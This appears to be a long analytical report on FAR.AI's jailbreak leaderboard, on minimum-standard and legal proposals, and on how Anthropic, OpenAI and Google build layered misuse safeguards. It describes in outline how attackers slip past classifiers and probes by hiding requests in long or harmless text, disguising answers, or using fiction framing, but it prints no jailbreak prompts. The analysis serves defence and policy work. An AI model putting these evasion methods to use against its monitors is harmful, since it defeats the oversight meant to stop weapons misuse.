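FAR.AI's graders didn't check accuracy, so a model whose jailbroken answers are detailed but wrong would fail even if no attacker could use them. Researchers at ETH Zurich, including Kristina Nikolić and Florian Tramèr, found that jailbreaking can make a model less accurate, an effect they called the jailbreak tax. In an experiment on a model trained to refuse mathematics, accuracy fell by as much as 92%. But Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax almost disappears in newer frontier models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on it, as do Timm and colleagues.

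That reply is convincing when the errors are accidental, but it doesn't cover a model that gives wrong answers because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model's lack of knowledge is then one of its safeguards, and perhaps a good one. If a user can get such a model to invent a confident but useless recipe, it fails the test even though its safeguards worked, so failure doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are poor.

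FAR.AI's lists of harmful details make this less likely, since a model that lacks the knowledge would be unlikely to guess what is on them. But the lists came from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and FAR.AI doesn't report that experts checked them, so an answer could score well by matching DeepSeek's mistakes.

### Other places to put the bar

One alternative is to count the hours a skilled attacker needs to break a model. This measure covers adaptive attacks and can distinguish between models that get the same result in FAR.AI's test. For example, two models might both yield no universal jailbreaks in the test, but an expert might then break the first in two days and the second in six weeks.

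Gleave already uses expert hours as an informal measure. His team needs weeks to break the best hosted models and has never needed more than a few hours for a frontier open-weight one. But passing FAR.AI's test would not show whether a model meets a standard of, say, 100 expert hours. Whoever set that standard would have to hire an expert and decide which one, since a person who has spent a month on one version of a model will probably break the next version faster. Expert hours are therefore useful for comparing a few important models, but they make a poor rule for every developer to check for itself.

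A safety case, a term from engineering, goes further by setting out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK's AI Security Institute proposes a process for misuse safeguards that ends in such an argument. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers they must stop. It then lists its safeguards, including those that keep people off the system and those that keep the other defences working over time. It gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and argues that all this satisfies the original requirement.

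An assessor following this process would treat a pass on FAR.AI's test as one piece of evidence. The pass is strong evidence that the safeguards can stop a novice with jailbreaks copied from the web, but weak evidence that they can stop a criminal gang with money and patience. If the requirement is to stop the gang, the assessor would also want adaptive red-teaming and some account of how quickly the developer notices and bans suspicious users. This process is the most sensible way to decide whether safeguards are enough for a purpose, but the developer writes its own requirement and can choose an easy one. The Institute encourages outside review, but reviewers who accept the requirement can only check whether the evidence shows it is met, whereas a shared minimum standard limits how easy the requirement can be.

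GovAI's proposals in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* combine features of both. GovAI asks developers to report results on shared benchmarks, as FAR.AI does, but also to report how often safeguards block harmless prompts. It wants a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards in different products. FAR.AI tested only the developers' APIs, so by GovAI's reasoning a pass there does not carry over to a chatbot app or to a cloud company that resells the model. GovAI also wants the requirements to tighten as models become more useful for biological weapons work. A result that was good enough in July 2026 might not be good enough for a more capable successor, even if the successor resisted the same attacks.

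GovAI sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. An assessor couldn't assign one from FAR.AI's test, because it doesn't examine access controls or monitoring after release. The levels are still a preliminary proposal and cover only biology. But they would show who a given model is protected against, which is probably what most users of the leaderboard want to know.

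### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "state of the art", but applies it to testing rather than safeguards. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out adversarial testing.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for these providers to show that they comply, is closer to FAR.AI's subject. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter, including Google and xAI, commit to safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code doesn't set a success rate or cost of attack. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. FAR.AI uses the term for defences that several competitors already run, which is closer to what the code calls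 best practice. A regulator could use FAR.AI's results as evidence that a model isn't sufficiently robust, but failing the Minimal Standard doesn't automatically breach the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches industry-consensus best practices, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a standard based on what other developers do. However, a developer can describe its approach without adopting those practices, and the law sets no minimum for jailbreak resistance. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model, and its main duties begin only in January 2027.

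In the United States, a developer's obligations depend largely on the safety policies it writes for itself. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind and xAI. Having such a policy evidently didn't prevent the results in July.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of public procurement. A government department could then refuse to buy a model that fails a named test, without waiting for legislators to agree on what "sufficiently robust" means.

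### Is a floor worth having?

The main argument for a minimum standard is that attackers can choose which model to attack. Suppose that four equally capable models take 200, 200, 5 and 1 hours to break. An attacker who knows this needs one hour, and doubling the resistance of the two strongest models would not change that. If only the weakest model improves to 200 hours, the attacker needs five hours, because they can switch to the next weakest. The attacker needs 200 hours only if both weak models improve to that level. Money spent on the best-defended model therefore does little to protect the public while an equally capable weak one is available.

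FAR.AI makes a milder version of this argument. Attackers don't know which model they can jailbreak, so they try several, and at each refusal they may give up or attract attention. Strong safeguards at one company therefore have some value even if another company has weak ones. A public leaderboard reduces that value a little because attackers can use it to choose where to start. The reduction is probably small, since people who trade jailbreaks on forums are likely to know already which models are weakest, and FAR.AI withheld the details of the successful attacks from its public report.

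Open-weight models are a more serious problem for the argument. The Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested models that users had stripped of their safety protections, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, and got responses to prompts about biological weapons and malware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that people have made thousands of altered models with software that removes these protections. If these count among the models an attacker can choose from, the attacker can use the weakest one without a jailbreak, and a minimum standard for hosted models achieves nothing.

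Whether open-weight models matter depends on the task. An attacker who needs help that only the best hosted models can give gains nothing from a weaker model that never refuses. A minimum standard therefore helps prevent misuse of capabilities that only hosted models have, and it stops working for each capability once an open model catches up. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. On this view, a minimum standard mostly delays misuse, which is worthwhile if governments and hospitals use the time to prepare.

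The main argument against a minimum standard is that developers will train their defences specifically to pass the test. FAR.AI describes its techniques in outline and offers the unredacted report to frontier developers. A company could generate a million combinations of these techniques, train a classifier to recognise them, and pass without making its model much harder to attack in other ways. Once a government buys only models that pass, the company also has less reason to improve its defences beyond the standard.

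FAR.AI intends some of this. Timm and colleagues suggest using their method to generate training data for safeguards, and a classifier is better for having learned to recognise a million combinations of common techniques. The harm comes when people still treat the score as a measure of general robustness. That has probably happened to older tests already, since the fixed attacks in *aiXamine* barely distinguished between models that an adaptive attack separated easily.

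FAR.AI plans to revise the Standard as new attacks appear, and says it held some attacks back. The held-back attacks could be more useful than the revisions. FAR.AI could run them on each model that passes and publish their success rates next to those for the listed attacks. A much higher rate for the held-back attacks would suggest that the developer had trained the model specifically against the listed ones.

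## The published defences and how they work

Under FAR.AI's Standard, a company whose model fails must decide for itself which defences to build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described safeguards they run on their own products, and Anthropic has also published detailed test results. A competitor could use this material to build a similar system, but not an exact copy.

### Two requests, layer by layer

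Suppose Heron, the imaginary hosted model from earlier, receives two messages. A cleaner asks which household products she should never store together. A man asks how to purify a legally restricted chemical and says he needs the details for a novel.

An input classifier screens both messages before Heron starts to answer. It has to run on all traffic, so the developer uses a small model that takes little compute and checks only whether a message touches on a sensitive topic. Both messages do, so both go to a larger classifier trained to tell harmful chemistry from harmless. It gives the cleaner's message a very low score. The man's talk of a novel keeps his score just below the blocking threshold, so both messages go through.

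Whether Heron answers now depends on its refusal training. In the simplest kind, the developer shows the model examples of requests to accept and to decline. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that some developers do little more than this. Anthropic has a second model score answers against written principles. OpenAI trains one model to find attacks on another, trains the target to resist them, and then trains the attacker to find better ones.

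OpenAI also trains its models to reason about its policies before they answer. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (its report on the model's testing and safeguards), OpenAI says this helps models resist attempts to get around safety rules. By reasoning about the policy, a model can work out that the purification steps would be just as useful outside the novel. A model that has only seen examples might treat the man's message as a request for fiction. Under an approach OpenAI calls safe completions, a model can answer only the harmless part of a request instead of refusing outright, so Heron might help with the scene and leave out the chemistry.

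Refusal training can also teach a model to rank instructions by source. A model receives text from its developer, the company whose app it runs in, the user, and web pages and tools. Ideally, the developer's rules outrank the user's instructions, and both outrank text from web pages. Timm and colleagues recommend strengthening this ranking. Some of the attacks they tested plant text where models tend to give it more weight, such as the system prompt, which holds an app's standing instructions. Anyone who uses a model through its API can write the system prompt, so the ranking protects against misuse only if the developer's rules stay above everything a customer can write.

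Suppose the man gets past these defences and Heron begins to comply, writing in its reasoning that it will now list the purification steps. A reasoning monitor detects this and blocks the answer before the man sees any of it.

If the monitor misses it, two more checks run on the answer as Heron writes it. An output classifier scores the text, and a probe scores Heron's activations. Both scores update with each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If either score crosses the threshold, the developer cuts the answer off, perhaps mid-sentence. The same checks run on the cleaner's answer, but the scores stay low, so she gets her list.

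Account enforcement works more slowly, by looking for patterns across conversations. If the man sends forty versions of his request in one night, the developer can ban him even if each looked innocent by itself. Gleave doesn't think bans give much protection yet, because people can open new accounts or buy them from resellers. He says Anthropic has stopped people in China from creating accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account can use the latest model. An attacker who got banned early would lose most of the money, and honest customers wouldn't have to prove who they are.

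### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's layer is the best documented of these. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and block. Their example for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier learns to block too much.

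A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful without refusing then writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds ordinary material from contractors as more examples of harmless use. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate a new training set.

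Sharma and colleagues used this data to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier predicts, at every token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Because the developer can't take back a decision to stop an answer, what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that alone proved unstable, so they blended it in gradually:

prediction = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

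The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic speaks of "over 3,000 hours". In their 113 reports, no one got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most anyone got it to answer in full detail was five.

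The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, with more categories of allowed content and smaller classifiers, to protect against chemical weapons alone. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The new classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

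The 3,000 hours and the 0.38%, which people often quote together, describe different systems. Red-teamers spent those hours attacking the prototype, whereas the 0.38% comes from the second version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of rules, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, far less than the prototype's 44% but more than four times the 0.38%.

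### Screening the whole exchange

Later testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, so that the output classifier, which processed the answer without the question, did not flag it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which processes the answer together with the question.

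This worked better but cost 50% more to run. They cut the cost by placing a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the final version, a probe does the first screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The first stage can flag exchanges liberally because a flag only leads to a closer check. The system blocks about one of every 110 exchanges that the probe sends for this check.

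In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
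| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Their one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions in half the detail. By contrast, four of the thirteen attacks on the last generation did answer all eight. (Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with automated tools and a lot of effort.)

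The final version adds less than 1% to running costs, assuming the last-generation system added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The refusal rate improved less than the usual comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table gives the last-generation design a rate of only 0.073%, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

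The final version had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is thin evidence that it is the most robust of the four. If it were no better than the last generation, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities, and would see one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the newer designs as a group is stronger. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Even this comparison assumes that all the attackers tried equally hard, although Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties along the way.

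Anthropic was also testing its own product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has since appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, so other researchers have at least reviewed the method.

### Sorting by topic first

OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harm. OpenAI introduced this screening for biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would apply the safeguards for its "High" capability level as a precaution.

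According to VentureBeat, classifiers scanned all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. The first stage caught 96% of content related to biology, and a "reasoning monitor" caught 84% of content related to weapons. The term here means a model that reasons before it reaches a verdict, not a monitor of the main model's reasoning.

A student who asks how vaccines work will therefore set off the first stage every time. This uses some of OpenAI's computing power, but it shouldn't bother the student as long as the second stage judges the question correctly. A topic is presumably also harder to disguise than a purpose. The man with the novel can hide why he wants the chemistry more easily than the fact that he is asking about it.

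OpenAI had added more layers by GPT-5.6, in 2026. The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, when a probe flags an answer, the system pauses it while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Other automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations. OpenAI says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has tried to put obstacles along the whole chain.

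OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because the figure covers activity that is only potentially harmful, the increase could come from catching more attackers or from blocking more legitimate security questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, who can send blocked requests to a less capable model.

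### Reading activations cheaply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now use probes, mainly because they need very little computation. The main model computes its activations anyway, and a simple probe only multiplies them by a set of weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

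Training a good probe is harder. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one gives a recipe for a toxin and the other discusses safety rules. The training data labels the first answer harmful and the second harmless. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position t in an answer according to the probe's own score there, z_t:

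weight of position t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all positions s

With τ set to 1, positions with low scores count for very little, so the probe is barely penalised for treating the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer is weighted heavily and gets a large penalty. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens prevents one odd word from triggering a block. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier that needs much more compute.

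Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they found that a simple probe, which averages its scores over the whole input, missed 99% of the attacks they had placed in long inputs. The harmless text pulls the average down. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 100 harmless ones score −1, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags the input. If the same 100 harmful tokens are inside a million tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −1 and the probe doesn't flag it.

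One remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the input, but any one of a million tokens can then trigger a false alarm. One probe that worked this way flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

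It did much worse against more elaborate attacks, missing 26% of those that developed over several messages and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also tuned the probes to avoid bothering ordinary users, counting a false alarm on an everyday request as ten times worse than a missed attack. Cyber requests are also hard to filter this way because so many are dual use.

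Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini". It is unclear from that description whether the API version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI jailbroke in the cyber domain, had these probes. The researchers tested the probes only on inputs to the model and left outputs for future work.

### Why layers don't multiply

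Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to a plane that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison holds if the engines fail for different reasons, but two engines sharing contaminated fuel may well fail together.

Take 1,000 harmful requests and two layers, either of which can block a request, and each of which misses 10%. The first layer lets 100 requests through. If the layers fail independently, the second misses 10% of those 100, so only 10 requests (1%) get past both. But requests that fool one layer often fool the other. If the second layer misses half of the 100, then 50 requests (5%) get through, even though each layer still misses only 10% overall. If both miss exactly the same requests, the second layer adds nothing. In general, when two layers have the same miss rate p and their misses have a correlation of ρ:

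share that gets past both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1, a correlation of 0.44 raises the share from 1% to 5%. An attacker who tries 20 different attacks would then expect one to work, and could keep using it.

A developer therefore needs to know which attacks each layer catches that the others miss. Sharma and colleagues came close to measuring this on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the earlier layers. Most of the reduction came from the classifiers, but these results date from early 2025, and Gleave says the best models have since become hard to jailbreak even without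 their outer layers.

A two-stage system like OpenAI's blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the 96% and 84% figures for ChatGPT agent apply to the same dangerous content, the two stages together miss between 16% and 20% of it, which is no better than the second stage alone. The first stage is there to save money. Other layers, such as refusal training, have to stop whatever the two stages miss.

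False alarms add up too, because the cleaner from the earlier example has to get past every layer that might stop the man. If either of two layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, together they may wrongly block up to 2%.

Gleave prefers a few strong layers to many weak ones, because even layers with quite different designs tend to fail together. If he could have only one, he would choose a monitor that reads both the model's reasoning and its answer. Attackers can usually disguise their request and can often get the model to disguise its answer, but they find it much harder to control the reasoning in between. Even a jailbroken model tends to spell out its plans in its reasoning, and Gleave says "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing". His second choice is to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, partly because this gives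 the monitor more to read. Both choices depend on models continuing to reason in text that a monitor can understand.

Gleave is more wary of probes, because an attack that disguises the main model's activations can fool the probe too. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked best as a pair, and that their errors had less in common than those of two separate classifiers. This doesn't settle Gleave's concern, which is about weaknesses the probe shares with the main model, not with another outer layer. The attacks they used also came from earlier red-teaming and weren't designed to fool this probe. Adding a probe to a text classifier therefore looks like a good idea, but replacing the classifier with a probe to save money looks riskier.

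### What another developer could copy

For each type of defence, developers have published some parts and held back others.

| Defence | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The general methods, such as scoring against written principles and reasoning about policy | The training examples and the detailed internal policies |
| Anthropic's classifiers | The design, example rules, the way to generate training data, the training formulas and test results | The training data itself, the exact production thresholds and some details that Anthropic left out for security |
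| OpenAI's monitors | The two-stage design, the use of probes and some detection rates | Internal guidance on biological misuse, the monitors' own reasoning and prototype safeguards |
| Google's probes | The designs and formulas, the error rates and the weight given to each kind of error | The user traffic and expert-written cyber prompts used for training |
| Account enforcement | That developers watch for patterns and ban accounts | The rules that trigger a ban |

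OpenAI has shown more to governments than to the public. In an update on its work with American and British government testers, OpenAI says it gave the UK's AI Security Institute its policy guidance on biology and let it read the monitors' reasoning, which helped the Institute find weaknesses faster. The same material would help an attacker, so OpenAI has a good reason to keep it private.

The defence that Gleave ranks first, a monitor that reads the main model's reasoning, has little published evidence behind it. Anthropic's two classifier papers and Google's probe paper don't test one. He bases his ranking on his team's experience of attacking these systems, which is valuable, but other developers can't examine it.

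The designs are therefore publicly described, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its tests and check the 0.05% refusal rate, because that would require Claude's activations and Anthropic's traffic. A competent developer could still write its own rules, generate its own data and train a classifier of the same kind. How well that classifier would work is much less certain, since it depends on data and thresholds that the developer would have to work out for itself.

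In Google's paper, Kramár and colleagues took a probe design that Anthropic researchers had published in 2025 and trained it to detect cyber misuse on Gemini. It caught 98% of attacks in long inputs, but it also flagged about 14% of harmless long inputs and three-quarters of harmless multi-message conversations about security, which would make it unusable in a coding product. This was an early, simple design applied to a harder domain, so the result is only weak evidence of how Anthropic's current system would transfer. The published description was enough for Google to build the probe, but Google's researchers then had to develop better designs of their own.

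## Whether these defences explain why two models passed

Anthropic and OpenAI both run layered defences, and FAR.AI infers that these are why both companies' models withstood its attacks. Timm and colleagues write cautiously that the strongest safeguards "appear to be the result of" more than a year of work on layered systems. They date this work from May 2025, when Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4, and July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, however, FAR.AI states the inference as fact.

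FAR.AI tested finished products, so it couldn't switch off a layer and see what changed. The zeros don't show how many layers were effective either. A universal jailbreak must succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests, so one safeguard that stopped more than a quarter of every attack's requests would produce a zero by itself. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that almost any single layer might catch 80% or more if built well. An attack that always worked on the model without safeguards would then work on at most 20% of requests, far too few to count as universal.

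### Requests stopped before the model answers

One clue FAR.AI published is how often each developer's system rejected the 360 requests, sent without a jailbreak, before the model generated anything. The table averages these rates over the two kinds of request (technical and openly harmful) and shows whether the random search found a universal jailbreak in the same domain.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
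|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100%, none found | 90%, none found | 99%, none found | 82%, none found |
| Cyber | 100%, none found | 88%, none found | 0%, found | 0%, found |
| Chemical | 100%, none found | 1%, none found | 1%, found | 39%, found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, none found | 11%, none found | 0%, found | 6%, found |
| Explosives | 100%, none found | 8%, none found | 0%, found | 0%, found |

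In nine of the twenty combinations of model and domain, the system rejected more than 80% of plain requests, and the search found no universal jailbreak in any of them. The search found a universal jailbreak for eight of the other eleven combinations. The remaining three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gemini provides the sharpest contrast. Google's system rejected 71 of the 72 biology requests and none of the cyber requests, and the search broke the model in cyber but not in biology. This suggests that early blocking helps, and Grok's chemistry results suggest why blocking only some requests isn't enough. Nearly all of FAR.AI's rates are whole multiples of 1/36, so the filters probably gave the same result each time for a given request. If so, Grok's filter rejects 28 of the 72 chemistry requests and lets 44 through. A universal jailbreak needs 54 successes, so every one that worked on Grok in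 chemistry must have got at least ten requests through that the filter rejects without a jailbreak. In biology, an attacker would have to get 41 such requests past Grok's filter, or 53 past Gemini's.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a developer can pass without rejecting many plain requests. OpenAI's system stopped only one of the 72 chemistry requests before generation, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Sol. Outer layers may still have played a part. The table leaves out any classifier or probe that cuts off an answer partway, and OpenAI has probes on Sol that can do this. It would also miss an input filter that recognises the wording of jailbreaks, because a plain request contains no such wording.

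Claude Fable 5's results are even harder to interpret. The system rejected everything, so there is no lightly blocked domain to compare with the others, and the main model was never tested on whether it would answer a plain request.

The expert's attacks most likely found zero universal jailbreaks in biology on Gemini, but this figure is less well documented than the zero for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues state outright that these attacks found none on Grok 4.5, down from ten on Grok 4.3. For Gemini, they write that no candidate they tested was universal in biology, but this statement appears beside costs they calculated from the random search. Gleave also said that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology, though he was discussing Claude Fable 5 at the time.

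xAI's system rejected 82% of biology requests on Grok 4.5. If it rejected few on Grok 4.3, a new filter would be the obvious explanation for the improvement between the two releases, but FAR.AI did not publish rejection rates for Grok 4.3.

### Why biology is different

Gemini's results in biology suggest that Google knows how to build a strong safeguard but hasn't applied it everywhere. Gleave stresses that he can't see inside the companies, but his explanation is that developers all started with biology and need about a year of work and outside feedback to make a safeguard reasonably robust. He suspects that chemical, nuclear and explosive threats were never a top priority for any of them.

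He also thinks biology is easier to defend. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, has sorted biological questions into those that anyone may ask, those for trusted users only, and those that a model should never answer. Questions about chemical weapons are harder to sort this way. International treaties name the agents, so the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry. Gemini's results therefore differ between domains both because its biology defence is stronger and because biology is easier to defend.

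But dual use can't excuse all the failures, because half of FAR.AI's requests openly state a harmful aim. A filter that reliably caught only those requests would limit every attack to 36 successes out of 72, and the model would pass. Google's system rejected none of the openly harmful cyber or explosives requests before generation. The model nearly always refused them when they came without a jailbreak, but Gleave says that jailbroken models complied with openly harmful requests about as readily as with technical ones. He can see why a developer might not bother with such a filter, since a real attacker would just leave out the motive. The filter would improve the developer's score much more than its security, at least for short conversations.

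### What expert effort adds

British government testers have seen a similar difference between domains. Davies reports that his team at the AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Because the model was the same in both cases, neither its developer nor its general ability can explain the difference. Davies attributes it to the developer's investment in defending against a narrow set of requests.

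That investment could have gone into outer layers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, notes that a monitoring model may guard against only one category of misuse. But a developer can also concentrate refusal training on biology. The comparison therefore shows that targeted work is effective, but not which kind of work was responsible.

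The Institute's best-known figure is a roughly 40-fold increase in the time its experts needed to jailbreak a system for biological misuse, from ten minutes to over seven hours, between two systems released six months apart. The Institute credits the progress to a combination of safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't separate their effects.

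The ten minutes also depended partly on luck. The experts broke the earlier system with a public attack, but had to invent a new one for the later system. If the first developer had patched the public attack a day before the test, the experts would have needed a different one, and the 40-fold difference might have shrunk to almost nothing, even though neither system's layers would have changed.

These figures are now out of date. Gleave's 2026 estimate is that breaking the best hosted models takes weeks. Two 40-hour weeks would be more than ten times the Institute's seven hours, but his estimate comes from a different team and isn't specific to biology, so it indicates only that the best models have become harder to break.

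The Institute's data do count against the idea that smarter models resist jailbreaks because they understand what the attacker is doing. With Gray Swan, it compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack, because an attacker can talk to it in a code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. The newest models may differ, but a developer can't assume its next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

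### Other reasons the models might have passed

The main models might have refused on their own, without their outer layers of defence. Gleave's team has tested some of the best models without these layers, and he says they have become hard to jailbreak, although his team usually succeeds. FAR.AI's static attacks are much weaker than those of a skilled team that can adapt, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have withstood all 1,500 without outer layers, which would explain its results in chemistry and explosives.

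Running the attacks on the bare model would settle this. If dozens were universal there, the outer layers must have been stopping them. FAR.AI may be able to learn something with less work from data it already has. For plain requests, it distinguished rejections by the surrounding system from refusals the model wrote, and it could publish the same breakdown for the 60,000 attempts it made on each model in the first stage. If Sol wrote most of the refusals in chemistry, refusal training would be the better explanation. If the system stopped most attempts first, the outer layers would explain more of the result, though nobody would know what the model would have answered.

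A result in favour of refusal training would change the sufficiency claim but not refute it, because developers have also published the general methods for refusal training. But a competitor would then have to retrain its main model, which takes longer than putting a classifier in front of it.

A very wide blocking margin could also produce a result of zero jailbreaks. Anthropic's system treated Gleave's question about sake as biology, so the margin around Claude Fable 5 is wide in places. The 100% rejection rate isn't evidence of a wide margin, because all 360 requests were harmful. To test whether the margin matters, a tester could send harmless questions from the same domains, loosen the filter until most of them got through, and then repeat the attacks. If universal jailbreaks appeared, the margin had accounted for much of the original result.

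Two results suggest that wide margins aren't the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol passed in three domains where OpenAI's system let most plain requests through to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 also yielded no universal jailbreaks, and an Opus model answered Gleave's sake question when Claude Fable 5 would not. That suggests Opus has looser filters, although Gleave didn't say which Opus version answered.

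Anthropic and OpenAI may also have patched similar attacks already. FAR.AI reworded most of its techniques, but rewording doesn't help against a developer that has trained on the underlying idea. Good classifiers are trained partly on known attacks, so earlier patching is a rival explanation only if the protection covers just the attacks the developer has already seen.

The attacks that FAR.AI held back would show whether the developers had mostly patched the attacks they knew about. If so, the held-back attacks should succeed much more often than the listed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI probably didn't pass by watching FAR.AI's traffic and fixing the weaknesses it found, because attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely worked even in FAR.AI's preliminary runs.

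A related worry is that the same people had already tested some of these companies' models. Davies says his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, and each time helped fix the weaknesses it found. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, those tests and a FAR.AI benchmark on persuasion led OpenAI and Google to fix problems in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The expert who chose 500 of the July attacks relied on experience of what tends to work, and some of those attacks may have targeted weaknesses that OpenAI had already learned about from FAR.AI.

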